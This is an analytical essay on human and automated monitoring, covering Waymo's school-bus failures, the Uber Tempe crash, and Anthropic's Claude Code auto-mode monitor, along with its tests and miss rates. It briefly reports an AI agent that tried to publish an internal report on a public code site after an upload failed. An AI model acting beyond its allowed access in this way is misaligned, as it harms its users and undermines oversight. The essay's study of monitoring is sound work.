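Waymo runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat and relies on remote workers to help in ambiguous situations. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company wrote that these workers offer guidance that the software can accept or reject. It described one exception, in which a specially trained worker can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said it had never used this option outside training.

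A remote worker of this kind answers questions from the car without having seen the previous minute of the trip. Because the worker does not follow the drive, they are not a monitor in the sense that Uber's operators were.

That arrangement failed in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. The details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and may change. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo with no one inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally,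 four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt.

The person in Tempe didn't correct a software failure, while the person in Austin undid a correct decision by the software. A person with the power to release a stopped car can introduce an error as well as catch one. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No," and its preliminary account doesn't describe what the worker could see or how many other cars the worker was handling. Waymo could reduce the harm from such an answer by giving it less weight. For example, if the software detects what may be a school bus, the car could stay stopped until its own sensors show that the stop arms are in, whatever the worker says.

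### The school bus recall

The January case came after Waymo thought it had solved the problem. Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passings in the school year that began in August 2025, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin district said that five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo had assured it that new software would fix the problem.

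Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would start again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already finished installing by November 17. Waymo said the update had meaningfully improved the cars' behavior, according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). The company declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

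In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, which is a reason to investigate, but NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed.

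The update may have reduced the problem, though it did not end it. Only about three months of school had passed before November 17, 2025, and about nine more passed before NHTSA opened its query. Even if the update halved the monthly number of incidents, most of them could still have come afterward. NHTSA's public filing conceals the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the document, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

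Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car and someone to follow up.

Waymo's broader safety evidence is much stronger. Over 127 million miles, its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, according to figures that Gioino cites. These figures can be right even if the school bus problem is serious, because a car that passes a stopped bus almost always does so without hitting anyone. The behavior therefore barely shows up in crash statistics until it kills a child. NHTSA had already opened a separate investigation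 in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

### What evidence justifies removing a monitor

A company that wants to remove its monitors often cites the distance its cars have driven without a serious accident. A short calculation shows how strong this evidence is.

Suppose the true rate of some event is r per mile, and each mile carries the same risk. The chance of getting through n miles without the event is:

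(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The chance of a clean record over n miles falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. If the true rate r were higher than 3/n, that chance would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

Tesla's cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, just before the company began removing monitors. If nobody died in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 3 per 800,000 miles, or one death per 267,000 miles. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a record with no deaths would rule out only rates more than about 300 times the national one.

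The table applies the rule to some other distances, on the assumption that nobody died in any of them.

| Miles without a death | Highest death rate not excluded | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 560,000 | One per 187,000 miles | 536 |
| 800,000 | One per 267,000 miles | 375 |
| 2 million | One per 667,000 miles | 150 |
| 127 million | One per 42 million miles | 2.4 |
| 300 million | One per 100 million miles | 1 |

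The first row is roughly the distance Uber's fleet had covered in its 50,000 trips around the crash route in Tempe. The third row is close to the total distance Tesla's cars had driven without monitors through September 2026. Even if a fleet had no deaths over a distance as long as Waymo's 127 million miles, its true death rate could still be about twice the national average.

No company can wait for 300 million miles of driving before each staffing decision, so it has to look at events that happen more often than deaths. Injuries are much more common, which is why Waymo can make a convincing claim about them. Minor crashes are more common still, but they predict deaths less well because many happen at walking pace in parking lots.

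The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Earlier miles become less relevant after a major software update or a move to a new city or faster roads. For example, a record of a million miles without incident in one part of Austin is better evidence of safety there than in Houston.

A more basic problem is that results from miles driven with a monitor reflect both the car and the monitor. Nearly all of the 800,000 miles in the example had a monitor aboard. To estimate how the car would do alone, a company has to find out what the monitors prevented. It can record each time a monitor took over, then replay the situation in a simulator to see what the software would have done.

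In a hypothetical fleet, monitors take over 200 times in 800,000 miles, and 14 crashes still occur. Replays show that 180 of the takeovers were unnecessary and 20 prevented a crash. Without monitors, the fleet would have had about 34 crashes, more than twice as many. If the replays had shown only one prevented crash, the case for keeping monitors would be much weaker.

The calculation should also count harm that monitors cause. When an Uber test car hit a parked car before the Tempe crash, its operator had taken control and was steering away from an oncoming car. If the software would have avoided both cars, that crash should count as harm caused by the monitor.

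Replays are limited because a simulated pedestrian may not behave like a real one. A company can check the replay results by removing monitors in stages. If it removes monitors from a random half of its cars and sends both halves to the same streets at the same times, any large difference in crash rates will show up sooner and be harder to dispute. Sending the cars without monitors to the easiest streets is a sensible precaution, but it prevents a fair comparison.

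Uber had nothing like this when it went from two people to one. It justified the change by citing how easily an operator could tag events. A better test would have been how often the second person noticed something the first had missed, which the company could have recorded while both were still in the car.

### One person and several AI agents

With AI agents, the equivalent decision is often informal. A programmer can open a second window and start another agent there without needing anyone to approve a staffing change.

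*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three customers use Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic published the article to promote the product, so it covers satisfied users rather than typical ones. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the automated vehicle company Nuro, usually has three or four agents working at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to review. Martin Emde, an engineer at the software company Gusto, started 2,425 sessions between December 2025 and August 2026, or about ten a day.

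Auto mode became Claude Code's default setting in 2026. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look harmful, so the user no longer has to approve every command. Anthropic reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

That figure makes it easy to underestimate how much supervision has declined. If each agent interrupts its user one-ninth as often, someone running four agents gets less than half as many interruptions as they once got from one. The work feels lighter, although the agents are doing four times as much and nobody reads most of it. Uber still had a person in every car after it went from two people to one, but someone running four agents can watch each of them for at most a quarter of the time, and nobody watches them overnight.

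Anthropic has better evidence for its change than Uber had, because it compared the automated monitor directly with the people it replaces. In the company's internal tests, the monitor caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they approved commands by hand. At Gusto, it blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of the sessions that Emde's team examined, which suggests that it is also active in practice. But the internal tests covered only dangerous actions. An engineer who reads along may also notice that an agent has misunderstood the problem or is building on a false assumption, even when no single command looks harmful.

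The rule of three applies here too. If none of Emde's 2,425 sessions did any serious damage, the upper bound on the rate of such damage is 3 in 2,425, or about one session in 800. At ten sessions a day, that rate would mean a serious accident roughly every 11 weeks. Eight months of trouble-free use by one busy engineer can't rule that out. A company can get a much tighter bound by pooling the records of hundreds of engineers, provided they use the agent for similar work and somebody would notice the damage.

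The engineers in Vorwerck's article have options for supervising agents that a car's operator lacks. Nuro's engineers block the most destructive commands, such as deleting whole folders. Zhou goes back to reviewing each step when an agent comments on a colleague's code, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every action by hand when an agent is working on live systems. These users keep a person watching where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and let agents run alone where someone can inspect the result and discard it.

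A team that wants to go from one agent per person to four can test the change first. For a few weeks, each person supervises one agent and logs every mistake they correct. The team then checks how many of those mistakes the automated monitor would have blocked, and how many of the rest a reviewer would have caught in the finished work. Only a person following along would catch the remaining mistakes, so these are the ones the team risks missing if each person supervises four agents.

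## Keeping a monitor attentive

Having an operator in every car doesn't ensure that someone is watching the road. Judging by her record, the Tempe operator was a reliable monitor. She had finished Uber's three-week training course, driven the crash route 73 times in autonomous mode, and never received a reprimand. Uber had also rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. But on the night of the crash, she spent about a third of the drive looking down.

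### The operator's last drive

About 15 minutes before the drive, the car's inward-facing camera recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console, below the tablet. According to streaming records, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse.

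NTSB investigators timed her glances on the video. The car was on public roads for almost 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down toward the console for 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It happened 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue.

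In roughly the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. She usually looked back at the road within three seconds, and may have felt that she was keeping an eye on it. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. She had been driving for about 45 minutes and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before.

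### How long an attentive driver would have had

The NTSB also estimated how much time the operator would have had to react if she had been watching the road. When the radar detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. When the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet from impact, the pedestrian had just entered the next lane, where a driver on a straight road would normally look.

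The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph when braking as hard as the road allowed. Subtracting that from the time to impact leaves the driver a little under 2 seconds to respond if the driver first saw her at the end of the curve, and 3.5 seconds if it was when the radar detected her. The NTSB rounded this to between 2 and 4 seconds.

This method slightly understates the time available. The 3.9 seconds is how long the car took to reach her at nearly full speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 70 feet, which the car would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds, so full braking could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before the actual impact. That gives an attentive driver roughly 2.8 to 4.5 seconds to react, minus the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up. The operator looked up at about the last moment when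 braking could have stopped the car, which left no time to react.

The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better in the dark than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV spotted a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so that distance is too generous for ordinary driving, but a driver leaving the curve needed to see only 243 feet.

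The NTSB analyzed how an attentive driver would have responded, but the operator was monitoring a car that could brake by itself. A monitor who sees someone in the road has to decide whether the car will brake before stepping in. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so an operator who followed that rule would have spent some of the available time waiting to see what the software did. The finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe is therefore less certain for a monitor than for a driver, though it is still reasonable because even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

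### Two ways attention fails

Psychologists have identified two reasons why people watch machines badly. The first is that people miss more signals the longer they watch. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why this happened on long watches. In experiments he reported in 1948, people watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

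The second is automation complacency, which depends on how rarely the machine fails. The NTSB reviewed research that found the effect in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A person with something else to do gives less attention to a machine that rarely needs it, which can be a sensible choice at any given moment.

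The vigilance decrement and complacency need different remedies. Breaks should help with the vigilance decrement, because a rested monitor starts the next watch fresh. Complacency can carry over from one day to the next and grow with every uneventful trip.

The Tempe record fits complacency better. The operator's longest glance away from the road came about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, and she had set up her phone before she left the garage. The NTSB called her behavior both a deliberate distraction and a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since someone who expected the car to fail soon would be unlikely to start a television show. But nobody knows when the habit began, because investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed video of her earlier trips.

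Complacency also means that improving the software can make a trial more dangerous. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, point out that the rate of uncorrected failures is the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the monitor doesn't correct. With invented numbers, suppose the software fails once every 100 miles and the monitor misses 1 failure in 100:

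1/100 × 1/100 = one uncorrected failure per 10,000 miles

The software then becomes ten times better and fails once every 1,000 miles. The monitor, who now sees a failure far less often, misses 1 in 5:

1/1,000 × 1/5 = one uncorrected failure per 5,000 miles

The monitor now misses twice as many failures per mile, even though the software has improved and the monitor steps in less often. A manager who counted only interventions would think the trial had become much safer. If the software kept improving, the trial would eventually become safer than it was at the start, because the monitor can't miss more failures than the software makes. The danger comes in between, when the software is good enough for the monitor to trust but still fails too often to run alone.

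### Leaving people the rare emergencies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before companies tested automated cars on public roads. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Uber's operators became responsible for responding to jaywalkers in this way.

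Taking over from an automated system is hard, partly because manual skills fade when people don't use them. A person usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. It also takes time to understand what a system is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who has to act within seconds can rely only on a quick look.

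She also argued, citing Mackworth, that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This is too strong, since Mackworth's subjects lost only about a tenth of their accuracy in that time. A road also offers more to look at than a radar screen. But she was right that an organization shouldn't build its safety case on unbroken human attention. She recommended automatic alarms for rare events, and then asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working.

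Bainbridge wrote that when a failure develops within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had only a few seconds to react, and Uber had switched off the automatic system most likely to respond in time. By Bainbridge's standard, the company should not have been testing at 45 mph.

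### Drivers followed for a month

Laboratory tasks last a few hours, so they can't show how monitoring changes over weeks. Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded ordinary drivers for a month in cars that steer themselves and control their own speed but need constant supervision.

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Drivers could use the car's Pilot Assist system as they liked, and cameras recorded what they did with their hands and eyes. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. The table shows the share of highway driving time in which people did something that occupied their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

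| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, people were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. Within a month, their distraction while using it had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. They used the system much more, and their training had emphasized its benefits, so they may have become complacent within days.

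However, the tripling is based on little driving. Groups A and B together used Pilot Assist for about four hours in the first two weeks and under two hours in the last two. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. Group C's result is based on much more driving, almost 26 hours, but it shows only that distraction was high, not when it developed.

The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), examined what happens when the car warns drivers who seem inattentive. It followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot over 12,161 miles. The car used force on the steering wheel as its measure of attention. If it sensed none for too long, it flashed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

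The drivers learned that the first reminder was silent and could last up to 15 seconds, and that nudging the wheel would end it. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts dropped from nine in the first week to one in the last, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Over the same period, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

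Mueller and colleagues see a hopeful side to this, because it shows that drivers adapt to whatever a car enforces. Autopilot required pressure on the wheel, and the drivers applied it. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so we can't tell from it whether those drivers would have paid even less attention if the car hadn't reminded them.

Neither study involved people whose job was to watch. The closest evidence on such people comes from Sydney, where Gerling Konrad and colleagues had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a city route. An infrared camera recorded where each person's head pointed at a busy junction, and software compared this with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. It classed attention as low in 10 of the 25 laps. The researchers also report that attention fell as people grew used to the technology. But their method sorts every set of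 laps into a higher and a lower group, so some laps would have counted as "low" even if everyone had watched well. The trial is therefore more useful for showing how to measure attention than for showing how attentive safety drivers are.

### Which countermeasures work

The simplest response is to shorten shifts. Before the Tempe crash, Uber let operators drive for up to 10 hours and required a break after 4.5. When it resumed testing, it limited each person to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2. Mackworth's results suggest that even 2 hours is too long. A crew of two could easily change seats every half hour. But a shorter shift would not have prevented the crash, because the operator was already looking away in the first 20 minutes.

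Gaze alerts address that more directly. Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. In Tempe, such a system would probably not have sounded for most of the operator's last 23 glances, since 16 of them lasted less than three seconds. It would almost certainly have detected the 26.5-second glance, and a supervisor who acted on the report immediately would have had more than 20 minutes to call her. Drivers in the Tesla study learned to work around an alert that had no consequence until its last stage. That is a good reason to send the first report to another person, and to count total time looking away as well as the length of each glance.

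Another approach is to give the monitor something to do, though the evidence is mixed and much depends on the task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that unrelated work makes complacency worse because it competes for attention. Control rooms traditionally use written logs to keep people alert, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, which helps them respond faster once they notice a hazard but doesn't make them watch the road.

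A task that is part of driving is more promising. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Owners whose cars let them steer a little without switching the system off were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey recorded what people said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. A trial could test a similar idea by asking operators to say aloud each hazard they see, which is hard to do without watching the road.

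The last option is to plant test events, which are false failures for the monitor to catch. In principle this addresses the cause of complacency by making failures less rare. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because people would stop trusting it. That is a reasonable concern in a factory, where an operator who distrusts a good controller may redo its work. Distrust matters less in a trial, where the system is unfinished and the monitor's job is to doubt it.

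The larger obstacle for cars is safety, because nobody should make a test car ignore a real pedestrian to see whether the operator is paying attention. Uber trained its operators with motorized dummies on a closed course and could have used them for surprise tests, but operators on a closed course expect surprises. To test a monitor of AI agents, a company can plant a dangerous request that never runs. Anthropic has done this on a large scale, though to measure people's attention rather than to improve it.

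### What approval rates show

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts and described "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

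A high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100 percent. The approval rate barely distinguishes the two. In this example, users who approve 97 percent are refusing more commands than a perfect reviewer would, possibly because they changed their minds about the task.

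The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret. It means that refusals fell by more than half, which could happen because people grew complacent or because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Anthropic contrasts the 97 percent with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39 percent of the time. So users don't approve everything they see. But a person can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and a plan is easier to read than a line of code.

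Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped monitoring the agent. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had a rule that in practice let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every permission prompt switched off.

### A test with planted commands

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's automated monitor.

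The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated monitor blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Automated monitor blocked | Automated monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
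| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the automated monitor to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the monitor stopped alone. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the commands but only about 5 percent of the 116 that the monitor missed. If their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of these instead of 6. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too, so a tired human reviewer added very little as a second safeguard.

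Testers also became less attentive during the session. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated monitor's catch rate stayed flat. Of the evidence on AI agents, this result is the closest match to the research on drivers. It doesn't separate the two mechanisms, though, because testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row had also been working longer. The people who reached that many prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

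The testers had reason to be less careful than real users, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. An engineer whose own database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6 percent. But people often try harder than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic designed this test of its own product and published the results to explain a change it wanted to make. The research company's role and the yes-or-no outcome give some protection against bias, but the results depend heavily on the choice of dangerous commands, and the monitor's developer is likely to think of the kinds of danger it built the monitor to catch. Even so, the gap between 14 and 89 percent is so wide that a less favorable set of commands probably wouldn't reverse it.

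Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

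### When the automated monitor became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. In March 2026 it announced the mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team plan customers, who had to turn it on themselves. Larger business customers were to get it within days. The company warned that the monitor could miss risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, while larger customers still had to opt in. In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps. Users who had chosen a different default could keep theirs.

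The automated monitor lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without a check, because these actions can do little damage or are easy to undo. For other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, a fast filter flags possible problems and a slower check then reasons about them. The monitor receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. In one case inside Anthropic, the monitor blocked an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

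Designing the monitor involved the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards that Uber faced with emergency braking. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from about 7 to 17 percent. The test used only 52 dangerous actions, all from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. The company has since strengthened the monitor.

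Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who had turned off all the prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every command carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The new default also changes what the person has to watch for. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A rough calculation shows why this could help. If 10 out of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a user who was asked about every command under the old default would see one dangerous command per 1,000 prompts. If the monitor catches 89 percent of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest, it blocks about 9 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. Almost one in five blocked commands is then dangerous, which is often enough to keep a person interested.

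The drawback, which Bainbridge identified, is that the user gets the hard cases after a long period of doing something else. The user may have no idea what the agent has been trying to do for the past hour. A prompt at that point should include the user's original request, the blocked actions and the reason for each block, which the user has time to read because the agent, unlike a car, can wait.

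People who review high-stakes changes by hand can still lose attention because dangerous requests are rare. Their employer can measure this by planting an occasional dangerous request that cannot run, at random times during the working day, and recording who refuses it. Reviewers should know that these tests happen but not when. If they catch 19 of 20 planted requests in the first month and 12 of 20 in the sixth, the employer has evidence of fading attention before a real dangerous request gets through.

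## Checking that monitors do their job

Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road, because it had fitted its test cars with inward-facing cameras. The recording from the crash car was clear enough for investigators to time the operator's glances to a tenth of a second. They found no sign that anyone at Uber had looked at her recordings before the crash.

### Uber's video checks

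Uber told the NTSB that its video reviews were random spot-checks, but the reviews usually followed a report of a possible violation, and supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video.

Nobody had reported the Tempe operator, so nothing prompted a check. By the night of the crash she had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode. In an interview with investigators, her supervisor did not mention reviewing any video of her.

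Her managers judged her on other evidence. Operators had a debriefing with a supervisor at the end of each shift, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. Uber also gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's operations report. An operator could meet all three criteria while still watching television at the wheel. She began driving alone during that quarter, and as far as the records show, no supervisor checked how she watched the road in that period.

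Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use the crash to argue that technical accounts of AI accidents leave out too much. They write that Uber's managers could have used the cameras to notice an inattentive operator but seldom did. They overstate the board's finding by calling the company's poor safety culture the official cause, but they are right about the cameras. An auditor learns much more from asking how many recordings somebody watched last week than from asking whether a trial records its monitors.

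### What 18 violations can tell us

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Under its phone policy, dismissal was only the maximum penalty. Some leniency was defensible, because Uber relied on operators to report one another, and people may keep quiet if a report will get a colleague fired. But under Uber's disciplinary policy, any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle was a "critical" infraction, in the same class as using drugs at the wheel, and would result in dismissal.

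If all 18 worked in Tempe, they made up about 7 percent of the operators there. Uber did not record how many recordings its managers watched, so this figure doesn't show that the other 93 percent obeyed the rule. Finding 18 violations in 20 recordings would mean that nearly everyone the managers checked was using a phone, while finding 18 in 2,000 would mean that fewer than 1 in 100 were.

Managers mostly checked recordings of people whom somebody had reported, and those people were more likely than others to have used a phone. The share of violations among the checked recordings would therefore overstate the problem across the fleet. The count of 18 probably understates the number of violators, because it leaves out those whom nobody saw.

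Reports also depend on witnesses, and after Uber cut the crew to one person, there was no one else in the car to report the operator. Reports could then have fallen while phone use rose, and a manager who tracked only reported violations would have seen an apparent improvement. The NTSB doesn't give the dates of the 18 cases, so we can't tell whether this happened.

A random sample avoids these problems. If a supervisor had picked 100 trips at random and seen a phone in three of them, the true rate would probably have been between 1 and 9 percent. If the supervisor had seen a phone in 12 of 100 randomly picked trips the next quarter, the increase would probably not have been due to chance, and Uber would have had evidence that monitoring was getting worse.

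### How many reviews would have been enough

A short formula gives the chance that random reviews catch a particular operator. Suppose she breaks the rule on a share p of her shifts, and a supervisor reviews n shifts chosen at random. Each reviewed shift is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching her at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

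If she breaks the rule on 20 percent of shifts, ten reviews have an 89 percent chance of catching her (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With no reviews, the chance is zero even if she breaks the rule every night.

| Shifts with a violation | No reviews | 1 review | 5 reviews | 10 reviews | 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
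| 50% | 0% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows how often the Tempe operator used her phone at work, so the 20 percent figure is only an example. She drove alone for about 20 weeks before the crash. With one random review a week, Uber would almost certainly have caught an operator who broke the rule at that rate.

The work would have been manageable, since watching ten minutes of video a week for each of the 254 operators takes about 42 hours, or less than three hours for each of the 16 supervisors. Ten minutes is only a small part of a shift, so a reviewer would miss some violations. Even if reviewers noticed only half the violations in the video they watched, 20 reviews would have an 88 percent chance of catching the operator in the example. A new habit is harder to catch, and if she had started two weeks before the crash, two reviews would have had only a 36 percent chance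 of finding it, even if reviewers noticed every violation in the video.

Random reviews can also prevent violations if operators know about them. An operator who expects a supervisor to watch part of one shift every week has a good reason to leave their phone in a bag. The outside consultants Uber hired after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks.

### Rules without enforcement

A missing drug test leaves a gap in the employee's file, so it is much easier to find than phone use, which can go unnoticed unless somebody watches the video. Uber had modeled its drug-testing policy on federal rules for commercial drivers and arranged for an outside company with a certified laboratory to run the tests, but practice differed from site to site. Pre-employment testing lapsed after May 2017. A clerk could have found the lapse by comparing a list of new employees with a list of test results.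 Apparently nobody made that comparison in the ten months before the crash, or nobody acted on it.

The phone policy was part of a larger booklet. Trainers went over the policy with new operators, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe reminded them of it. The operator signed a general promise to follow the driver program's rules, but Uber had no record that she had received or signed the phone policy itself. Her file contained a signed nondisclosure agreement but nothing she had signed about the penalties for breaking the phone policy.

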